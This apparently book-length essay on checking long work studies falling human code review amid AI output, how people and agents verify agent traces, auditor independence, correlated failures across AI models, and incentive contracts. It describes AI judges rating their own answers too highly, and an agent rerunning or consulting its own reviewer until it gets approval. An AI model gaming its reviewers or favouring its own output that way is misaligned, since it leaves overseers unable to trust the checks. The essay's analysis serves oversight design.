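Many long tasks are only partly testable. If an engineer spends a month making a database faster, an afternoon of tests will show whether it is faster, but probably won't show that it now loses one record a year. How hard a long job is to check therefore depends mostly on how much of what the client wants can be tested without reading the work.

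### When code outran its reviewers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months, and by then it was labeling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

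The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume.

| What human reviewers did | Per 100 pull requests before | Out of the 310 that replaced them |
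|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | about 145 |
| No review | 11 | about 100 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number without any human comment roughly quadrupled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. A reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment, but this pattern is what you would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and approved the rest quickly. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount to read grew faster than the number of pull requests.

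The company did not make careful review faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged changes that received a human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish, compared with about 73 hours in 2026. He et al. conclude that the company kept up by bypassing human review, mostly by sending work to AI reviewers instead. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

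### What the unchanged revert rate means

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests when human review decreased. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, because developers would probably have reverted more changes if less review had let much more bad code through.

A slower decline could easily leave the revert rate unchanged, because developers only revert a change if they notice something is wrong. Suppose 4% of changes are bad and developers soon notice and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 2%. If the share of bad changes rises to 6%, but developers now know the code less well and notice only a third of them, the revert rate is still 2%. Much of the growth came in early 2026, so the figures wouldn't include bugs that take a year to surface.

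Developers can also leave a bad change in place and repair it with another one, which AI makes easier. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers were submitting 2.6 times as many bug fixes and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or for bugs in the new AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. This is some evidence against the fixes being for bugs in the new code, but the researchers didn't check whether the later changes touched the same files.

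A more favorable explanation is that human review had not been preventing many reverts. Most review comments are about things other than bugs, and the automated reviewers may have caught many of the bugs that people used to catch. If so, the company's reliability came mainly from its developers and tests, and human reviewers contributed less than their approval rights suggest. The revert rate fits both this explanation and a slow decline. Planting known errors in pull requests and counting how many got through would help distinguish them.

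### Whether other projects show the same pattern

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar decline in review in open-source AI projects. They compared pull requests from early 2024 with those merged from late 2025 to mid-2026 at 224 organizations. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate on AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% on the others.

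About 80% of pull requests without detected AI use received a human review throughout, so a company that tracked only this share would have seen no change. But regular contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code. If reviewers write the same number of comments on three times as much code, comments per line fall to about a third, so the decline may mostly reflect reviewers spreading the same amount of attention over more lines.

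Comments per line are an imperfect measure of attention, because a long, repetitive change may not need many comments. The comparison between the two groups is also imprecise, because Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end, and many of the others were probably AI-assisted too.

Some open-source data suggest the opposite trend. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that more than half of the merged pull requests by AI agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen toward 14%, the usual level for human work. But for 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. Agents' work gets either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer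 or as the author.

The choice of projects also affects the measured review rate. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) reports that 61% of pull requests by AI agents received no review. In projects that also had human-written pull requests in the sample, 29% of the AI pull requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the human-written ones. But people did less of the reviewing in these projects when the pull request came from an AI agent. Humans alone reviewed 8% of the AI pull requests that got a review, compared with 25% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on the AI pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed test.

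AI review tools don't seem to have solved reviewers' workload problem. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24. Developers reported that AI-written code had made reviewing more burdensome, which could lead to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The tools may still help, because developers with the heaviest workloads may be the most likely to use them. Only 9% of the developers contacted gave usable answers, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

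Some of the change may be useful. In the same survey, 71% said their reviews now focused more on higher-level matters such as design and intent. Design mistakes probably do the most damage if nobody finds them until the end of a long job. A reviewer who leaves the individual lines to a machine could have more time to look for design mistakes, provided the machine does its part well.

### People checking an agent's record

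A better summary of an agent's work might let a person check more of it in the same time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. The agent leaves a trace, a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of those three arrived at the right answer.

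The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which is understandable because a sensible plan can include one bad step. The tasks differed between summaries, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable.

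For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the trace, so that clicking on a requirement showed the evidence for it. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. The reported figures imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the improvement came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers.

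With the new display, participants took about 230 seconds on average to catch a wrong answer, instead of 271. But their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Green check marks may have contributed, because the display showed one beside every requirement listed as met in the trace, even when the trace was wrong.

With 12 people in each study, a real improvement in accuracy could have gone unnoticed. The tasks were also short enough to redo in a browser, and many participants did so. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that this helped people using the old display to keep up. Nobody can redo six weeks of work to check it, so the same participants would probably do worse on a long job.

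### Agents checking long work

If people can't read everything, the remaining option is to have an agent check the work against its sources. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) tested how well a model can do this when no stronger model is available to check it. The model attempts a task ten times. Without seeing any correct answers, it then compares the attempts, looks for evidence in the original files, picks the best attempt and revises it.

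An example from the paper shows why this needs two kinds of checking. Three attempts report a company's annual revenue. Two take $100 million from a draft report, and one takes $120 million from the final report. Because they disagree, the checker finds out which report is current and settles on $120 million. But the company reports in euros and all three attempts give the figure in dollars, so comparing them would not reveal that mistake. The checker also has to look for reasons to doubt the parts on which every attempt agrees.

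On a set of banking, law and consulting tasks, when all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the correct value 74% of the time, but the most common value was correct only 47% of the time. A majority vote would therefore often discard the correct value.

On five collections of long office and programming tasks, the full procedure raised the average score by 6.2 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 for Opus 4.8, compared with a single attempt, but Opus still reached only about 56 out of 100. The procedure also took a lot of computing time, since it required ten attempts and then an investigation, but it used that instead of a person's time.

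The procedure helped mainly where the attempts differed. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, choosing among attempts that disagreed gained about six points over their average score. When all ten gave the same answer, the gain was only 0.6 points. In about 70% of the shared errors that the checker examined but missed, it had tested an earlier step that was correct, while the error was in a later one. So in a long job, a checker can miss an error because it confirms one part of the chain and stops too soon, as well as because the error is far from its effect.

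Zhang and colleagues then let the model write its own checking instructions by studying its past failures. Starting from a list that people had written, the model produced instructions that added 6.8 points on new banking, law and consulting tasks. One new instruction was not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matched the other attempts. The model learned this from practice tasks that a grader had already marked, so somebody still had to decide what counted as a correct answer.

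## Independence: who chooses, pays and checks the checker

Ten matching answers from the same model can still be wrong, because the model may make the same mistake each time. A second check adds much less if it isn't independent of the first. People use "independent" to mean two different things.

A checker is independent of the worker if the worker has no influence over the result of the check. That means the worker doesn't choose the checker, pay the fee or decide who gets the next checking job. Two checks are independent of each other if a defect that one misses is no more likely than usual to get past the other.

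A checker can easily have only one of two things: the ability to find errors and the willingness to report them. If the contractor's sister reviews the refund program, she may notice every error and keep quiet about the worst one. Two strangers who learned currency conversion from the same faulty handbook have no reason to hide each other's errors, but both will miss the same one.

### When the polluter pays the auditor

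Some of the best evidence on influence over auditors comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that could pollute heavily must hire a private auditor, who measures their air and water pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement at about half of 473 plants for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

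They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 per audit from a central fund. Other plants paid their auditors roughly $480. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges'.

The ordinary fee was too low to cover a proper audit at most plants, so auditors had probably been making up some of their readings. The colleges tested this by visiting some of the ordinary plants too. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously close to the limit. 73% of them were between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

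Across all pollutants, auditors at the ordinary plants reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, while the colleges found 56%. At the plants with the new system, the gap was about 80% smaller, at roughly five percentage points. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come only from finding more honest auditors.

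The plants also polluted less, presumably because the regulator was now more likely to find out. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). But the share of readings within the limit didn't rise significantly, because the reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator punished extreme violations far more often. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

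It is uncertain how much pollution fell, because the estimate depends partly on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the fall was only 0.11 standard deviations. The evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger.

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and some of the changes probably wouldn't work alone. For example, without rechecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and keep making up readings. If plants still chose their auditors, lenient auditors would attract clients even with some rechecks.

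Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. But the bonus began at all of these plants at the same time, so something else may have caused the jump. A company that copies only one part of the package, such as the random rechecks, shouldn't expect an 80% improvement.

### Who checks the auditors

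In the Gujarat experiment, colleges checked the auditors' work, but the design included no check on the colleges. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken in the long run if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

American companies also hire and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB inspects some of each large audit firm's work every year. Its inspectors report a serious deficiency when the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency. The first four firms in the table are the Big Four, which together audit about 80% of the US stock market by value.

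| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficiency means the auditor's evidence is incomplete, but the accounts may still be right. In one audit, Deloitte hadn't tested any controls over the prices that some of the client's business units used to record revenue, and one of its samples was too small. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) lists three deficient audits and no case in which the inspection led to corrected accounts or a changed opinion. But the inspectors see the auditor's files, not the company's books, so they often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong.

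The firms say their audits have improved, and EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, is skeptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Audit firms can challenge draft findings before publication, and Kramer suspects that the board removed some of those findings.

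The evidence for this is indirect. The Big Four's latest reports are dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date. This might mean some firms challenged the findings and the board needed time to consider their objections. Kramer admits this is speculation, because the process is confidential.

Both explanations fit the figures, because the published rate depends on how many audits are deficient and on how many of those the inspectors report. Suppose 40% of the inspected audits are deficient and the inspectors report half of them, which gives a rate of 20%. The rate would fall to 8% if only 16% of audits were deficient and the inspectors still reported half of them, or if 40% were deficient and the inspectors reported only a fifth.

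Kramer puts the odds that chance alone explains the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the improvement could still reflect a change in which audits the inspectors chose. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, and the PCAOB cautions that results aren't necessarily comparable from year to year. They choose too few at random to show whether audits improved overall. For example, they found no serious deficiencies in the 24 Deloitte audits they chose at random in 2024 and 2025, but even if 10% of all Deloitte's audits were seriously deficient, there would be an 8% chance of finding none in a sample that size.

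Some of the improvement is probably real, because the rate was already falling before the new board members arrived and fell at all six firms. The new chair took office in February 2026, after the inspection year ended, so the new leadership is more likely to have affected which findings the reports included than what the inspectors found. A comparison of the draft and final reports would help, and Kramer suggests that the firms' clients ask for one. Another team could also re-inspect a random sample of the same audits, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

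### Programs that fail together

Two checkers can be free of anyone's influence and still make the same mistakes. Engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program for the same job. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

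Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on another million.

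Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students hadn't copied from each other, but they found the same things difficult. One part of the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which a programmer can do by measuring the angle at one of them. If they do, the angle is zero when that point is at one end and 180 degrees when it is between the other two. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half the faults appeared in at least two programs, and students at different universities made the same mistakes.

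Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In the original paper, the researchers had acknowledged that they tested one fairly small program and that most of the students had little work experience. They concluded that several versions may be less reliable than the usual calculation predicts, not that they are useless.

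Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and got a similar result. They tested 48 programs written by different models in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake again involved geometry. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. That circle can be much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

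Using a different coding tool, such as Cursor instead of Claude Code, made identical failures only slightly less common. When both programs in a pair failed at least one test, they failed exactly the same tests in 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools.

Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times in a million tests, while groups of three deciding by majority vote averaged 131 failures. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. The improvement therefore came largely from outvoting that program. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

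### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much shared mistakes reduce the benefit of voting. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 24% when all five came from the same model. Asking the model to think step by step or to be creative made hardly any difference.

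The failures coincided more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a program has to handle, where a second opinion would be most useful. Many of the models were small or old, so current ones may share more or fewer mistakes.

The evidence on whether better models share more mistakes is mixed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways.

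Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so both can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict. A high rate of such agreement among AI models shows that a client can't treat each additional model as an independent opinion, but it doesn't show that models are worse than people in this respect.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the other models often outvoted it. When models disagree, looking up the answer would therefore be better than counting votes.

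### What agreement hides

Shared mistakes also make capture-recapture too optimistic. In the earlier example, reviewers A and B found 20 and 15 defects, with 10 in common. Together they found 25 different defects out of an estimated 30, so about five seemed to remain.

Now suppose the program has another 20 defects that neither reviewer can see, because both misunderstand the discounts for foreign customers. Their lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 30. But the program has 50 defects, so 25 remain undetected and Reviewer A's detection rate is 40% rather than the estimated 67%.

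Two copies of the same AI model could be even more misleading. If each copy finds 20 of the 50 defects and they have 18 in common, the estimate is

20 × 20 / 18 ≈ 22.

The copies have found 22 different defects, so the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining defects, even though 28 remain. The estimate falls as the reviewers become more alike.

A different kind of check can expose the problem. Suppose the wholesaler asks some customers to check their own refunds, and they find 12 defects, six of which are among the 25 that reviewers A and B found. The reviewers caught only half of the customers' defects, so they probably caught only about half of all defects. The formula now gives 25 × 12 / 6, or 50. This assumes that customers are about equally likely to notice every defect, but they may overlook refunds that are too generous. Even so, the customers' check showed how much the reviewers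 had missed, although it found fewer defects than either reviewer did.

### AI judges and their own answers

AI models that judge other models' work often rate their own answers too highly, which researchers call self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. All eight models favored their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other models did.

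A model might rank its own answers highly because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a paper from January 2026, criticizes earlier studies for mixing up self-preference and quality. Ansari and colleagues largely avoid this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the answer's quality can't explain the difference, though the comparison doesn't show which judge is right.

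Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models whether code would pass certain tests, then compared their verdicts with the actual results. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass failing code it had written as failing code from unrelated models. This was an extreme case, as the ratio was below two for nine of the twelve models tested as judges. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct.

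This could simply be another case of coinciding errors. A model that misreads a problem when writing code will probably misread it again when judging the code, whether or not it recognizes the code as its own. In another test, a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

Writing style may also contribute to self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no writing style to recognize. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know which model had made each selection. But labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, even when the label was false.

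Ansari and colleagues found instead that naming the authors made self-preference slightly weaker, so the effect of labels seems to depend on the task. Hiding the author's name is easy and probably worth doing, but their results show that it isn't enough to prevent self-preference.

### When a model checks its own copy

An AI model that reviews a copy's work has no fees or clients to lose, which gives it an advantage over the auditors in Gujarat. But it may share all of the copy's blind spots. If the first copy misunderstood the discount rules, the second will probably make the same mistake and approve the refunds.

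The worker can also regain influence by controlling the review. Suppose an AI reviewer wrongly approves a faulty program 20% of the time, and its verdict varies at random from one run to the next. A contractor who runs it five times and shows the wholesaler only the best result has a

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

chance of getting an approval. This is much like a plant in Gujarat shopping for a lenient auditor. The wholesaler should choose the reviewer itself and see the result of every run. An agent that can call its own reviewer and keep revising until it approves causes a similar problem, so the final review should come from one the agent hasn't been able to consult.

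Mixing models helped somewhat in Nogueira and colleagues' test, but voting still achieved less than half of the possible improvement. A second company's model is therefore probably a better reviewer than a copy of the model that did the work, but not a fully independent one.

Tools can help more when they don't rely on a model's judgment. A program that runs the code and compares the results with known totals won't misread the code the way a model might. But somebody has to supply those totals. If the agent that confused the two circles also writes the tests, it will probably repeat the mistake in them, and the faulty code will pass.

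New evidence can catch mistakes that every model would make from the same documents. Asking the banks exposed Wirecard, and new concrete tests exposed Testwell. For the refund job, the reviewer should get the original customer contracts, not just the agent's summary of the discount rules. If the summary leaves out a discount, ten different models that read only the summary could all approve the same wrong refunds, while a single reviewer with the contracts might notice the mistake.

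## Penalties, bonds and liability

Even a reviewer who has the contracts will miss some mistakes, so it helps if the contractor has a reason to avoid them. Penalties can provide that reason even if the client's check misses most mistakes, as long as the contractor loses enough when the client finds one.

### When a shortcut pays

The standard model comes from the economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more that way than from other uses of their time. The same reasoning applies to a contractor who is tempted to cut a corner. Let *g* be what the contractor gains from the shortcut, *d* the chance that the client finds it, and *L* what the contractor then loses. The shortcut doesn't pay if

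*d* × *L* > *g*.

Suppose a builder has a $1 million contract, and the client holds back 5%, or $50,000, for a year after completion. Leaving out a waterproof layer inside a wall would save the builder $30,000, and the client has a 20% chance of finding out within the year. If the client could then keep the full $50,000, the builder's expected loss would be $10,000, so the builder would still gain $20,000 on average by leaving the layer out.

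The shortcut remains profitable until the builder has $150,000 at stake (20% × $150,000 = $30,000) or the chance of detection reaches 60% (60% × $50,000 = $30,000). The client could also raise both, for example to $75,000 and 40%.

Raising the penalty is usually cheaper than improving detection, because detection takes more inspectors, while a fine only moves money between parties. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few very harshly. But with a 2% chance of detection, the builder would have to face a loss of $1.5 million to be deterred. That is more than the whole contract is worth, and probably more than the builder owns.

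Large penalties also hurt honest builders if inspectors make mistakes. If an inspector wrongly blames a careful builder 5% of the time, a $150,000 penalty costs careful builders $7,500 on average, and they will raise their bids to cover it. The penalty also deters less, because being careful no longer fully protects the builder. With a false alarm rate of *a*, the condition becomes

(*d* − *a*) × *L* > *g*.

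In the example, the builder would need to have $200,000 at stake instead of $150,000. An inspector who blamed careful builders as often as careless ones wouldn't deter anyone.

In Becker's model, a harsher punishment deters people who dislike risk more than a higher chance of conviction does. A cautious builder might therefore avoid a shortcut that carries a small chance of ruin, even if it paid on average. Becker notes a common belief among judges that the chance of conviction matters more, but in his model this is true only of people who like risk.

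### What each contract term changes

Retention puts part of the builder's payment at stake and gives faults some time to appear. The client already holds the money, so they don't have to sue for it. At 8% interest, waiting a year for $50,000 costs the builder $4,000, which they will probably add to the price.

A warranty obliges the builder to repair defects that appear within a set time. It raises the chance of detection, because two winters of rain can expose flaws in a wall better than most inspectors can. If a leak has a 40% chance of appearing under warranty and costs $100,000 to repair, the builder's expected loss is $40,000, which is enough to deter the $30,000 shortcut. Clients pay for the warranty through higher prices, and they also pay for the repair if the builder has gone out of business by the time it is needed.

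A performance bond protects the client if the builder fails to do the job. A bank or insurer, known as the surety, promises to compensate the client or get the work finished, up to a limit. The builder pays the premium and normally passes it on in the price. Unlike ordinary insurance, the bond leaves the builder liable, because the surety can usually reclaim its losses from the builder. The bond may even increase *L*, since sureties often require the owners of a small company to guarantee the debt personally. Sureties also check a builder's finances before issuing a bond, so some unreliable builders never get the contract.

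Liquidated damages are a sum that the parties agree on in advance for a particular breach, most often a fixed amount for each day of delay. Because the date is easy to check, a delay is almost certain to be detected, and even a modest sum gives a builder a strong reason to finish on time. The builder will add something to the bid to cover the risk of having to pay.

But a penalty for delay can make other shortcuts more tempting. Suppose the builder is behind schedule, owes $2,000 for each late day, and could save ten days by skipping the waterproofing. The gain from skipping it rises from $30,000 to $50,000. With $50,000 in retention, the client would have to be certain of finding the missing layer to deter the shortcut. Setting an enormous penalty for every breach wouldn't solve this, because courts in many countries refuse to enforce sums far out of proportion to the client's interest.

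Architects, engineers and accountants can also owe damages if they fail to take reasonable care, and the damages can be much larger than their fee. Suppose an engineer could save $30,000 by skipping some calculations, and the resulting mistakes would cost the client $500,000. If the client has a 20% chance of discovering the cause and then a 50% chance of winning the case, the engineer's expected loss is $50,000, which is more than the savings.

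Professional liability insurance makes the client more likely to collect, but it weakens the engineer's incentive. If the policy pays everything above the first $25,000, the engineer's expected loss falls to $2,500, not counting any increase in later premiums. Policies generally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but the insurer first has to find out that it was deliberate. The engineer passes the cost of the premium on to clients through higher fees.

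### Which evidence should affect pay

Retention and warranties make the builder's pay depend on evidence that arrives after the work is finished. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Holmström worked out when extra evidence allows a better contract. His Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains that the client should use extra evidence if and only if it adds information about what the worker did. It doesn't matter if the evidence arrives late, and even unreliable evidence can be useful.

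In Holmström's example of break-in insurance, a homeowner can make a break-in less likely, say with a better lock, but the lock doesn't affect how much a burglar takes. The homeowner should pay a fixed amount after any break-in, to give them a reason to buy the lock. The insurer should cover the rest, however large the loss, because its size is not evidence of whether the homeowner bought the lock.

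Suppose customers later complain about 5% of the carefully written refund programs that pass the wholesaler's tests, and about 20% of the carelessly written ones that pass. A complaint is then four times as likely after careless work, so the contractor's pay should depend on complaints, even though careful contractors sometimes get them too. If complaints depended only on how irritable the customers were, the contractor's pay should not depend on them.

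The same reasoning supports comparing workers with each other. If rain delays every builder in a city, a client learns more about one builder by comparing his delay with the others' than by looking only at the date he finished.

These results assume that the worker dislikes risk. Holmström notes that the problem of hidden action can disappear if the worker doesn't mind risk, because the worker can then bear the full consequences of the job. Later research also found exceptions. In *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design*, Dye and Sridharan (2005) studied a worker who also has to report honestly when a project is ready, and found that whether a signal belongs in the contract depends partly on how severe the conflict between client and worker is.

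### When effort moves to the measured part

Holmström's 1979 model has only one kind of effort. Real jobs usually require several, and the client can measure some much better than others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that rewarding the measured part can then make the whole job worse. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, have a reason to spend less time teaching creative thinking and more on the narrow skills tested.

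Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why few home remodeling contracts reward or penalize the builder for timing, even though builders often finish late and delays can be miserable for the people living in the house. Such clauses are common in commercial construction, they argue, because commercial buildings are more standardized, so the buyer can specify the quality and check it. A homeowner can check the date but may not be able to tell how much attention the builder paid to the details.

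In their model, the builder divides effort between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which the homeowner can't. If the contract rewards speed at all, the builder puts all the effort into speed. With a fixed fee, the builder gains nothing by neglecting either one, so is willing to divide the effort as the homeowner asks. The fixed fee is better because the model treats a job done with no care as worthless.

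This extreme result requires that the builder find speed and care equally tiring and be willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Holmström and Milgrom also acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through, and that would nullify a deadline. But the basic problem doesn't depend on the extreme assumptions. If the wholesaler paid for each invoice processed, the contractor would have a reason to guess at the difficult ones.

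A client can respond by measuring the neglected part better or by weakening the reward for the other part. The advice to use every informative signal therefore does not always hold, because even a perfectly accurate measure of speed can do harm if it draws effort away from something important that nobody measures.

Holmström's lecture applies this to the American bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers. As the targets rose, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank made about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties, but the managers received the bonuses. The deterrence condition has to hold for the people who decide whether to cut corners, and a fine on their employer may not change their decision.

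### Certain audits in Indonesian villages

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested how people respond when they know an inspection is coming. The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface roads with government money, typically about $8,800 per village. An elected local team bought the materials, hired the workers and reported what it had spent. The money came in three installments, and the team had to account for each at a village meeting before receiving the next. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of projects. In randomly chosen areas, Olken arranged for every village to be told before construction began that its project was certain to be audited.

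To estimate how much money went missing, Olken sent engineers who worked separately from the auditors. They dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The researchers also built four short test roads to measure how much material gets lost during construction. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village had reported. On average, 27.7% of the spending was missing in villages with the ordinary chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one.

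The size of the reduction is somewhat uncertain. The basic comparison gives 8.5 percentage points, but one adjustment for differences between areas lowers it to 4.8 points, which is not statistically significant. When Olken included smaller structures built along with the roads, such as retaining walls, the reduction was about nine points and significant in all three versions of the analysis.

The improvement came from the expectation of an audit. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits took place, and villages that also had an audit during construction did not do significantly better than the others. In the earlier formula, the threat of an audit was enough to lower *p*.

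The audits were also worth their cost. J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that each audit cost about $500 and left the village $245 better off after all costs.

But when villages expected an audit, more of the jobs went to project officials' relatives, and the auditors didn't check who was hired. This may be another case of people shifting their misconduct to something the inspector doesn't check. It could also be harmless, since officials who wanted a better road may have hired relatives they trusted to work hard.

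### Why so much money was still missing

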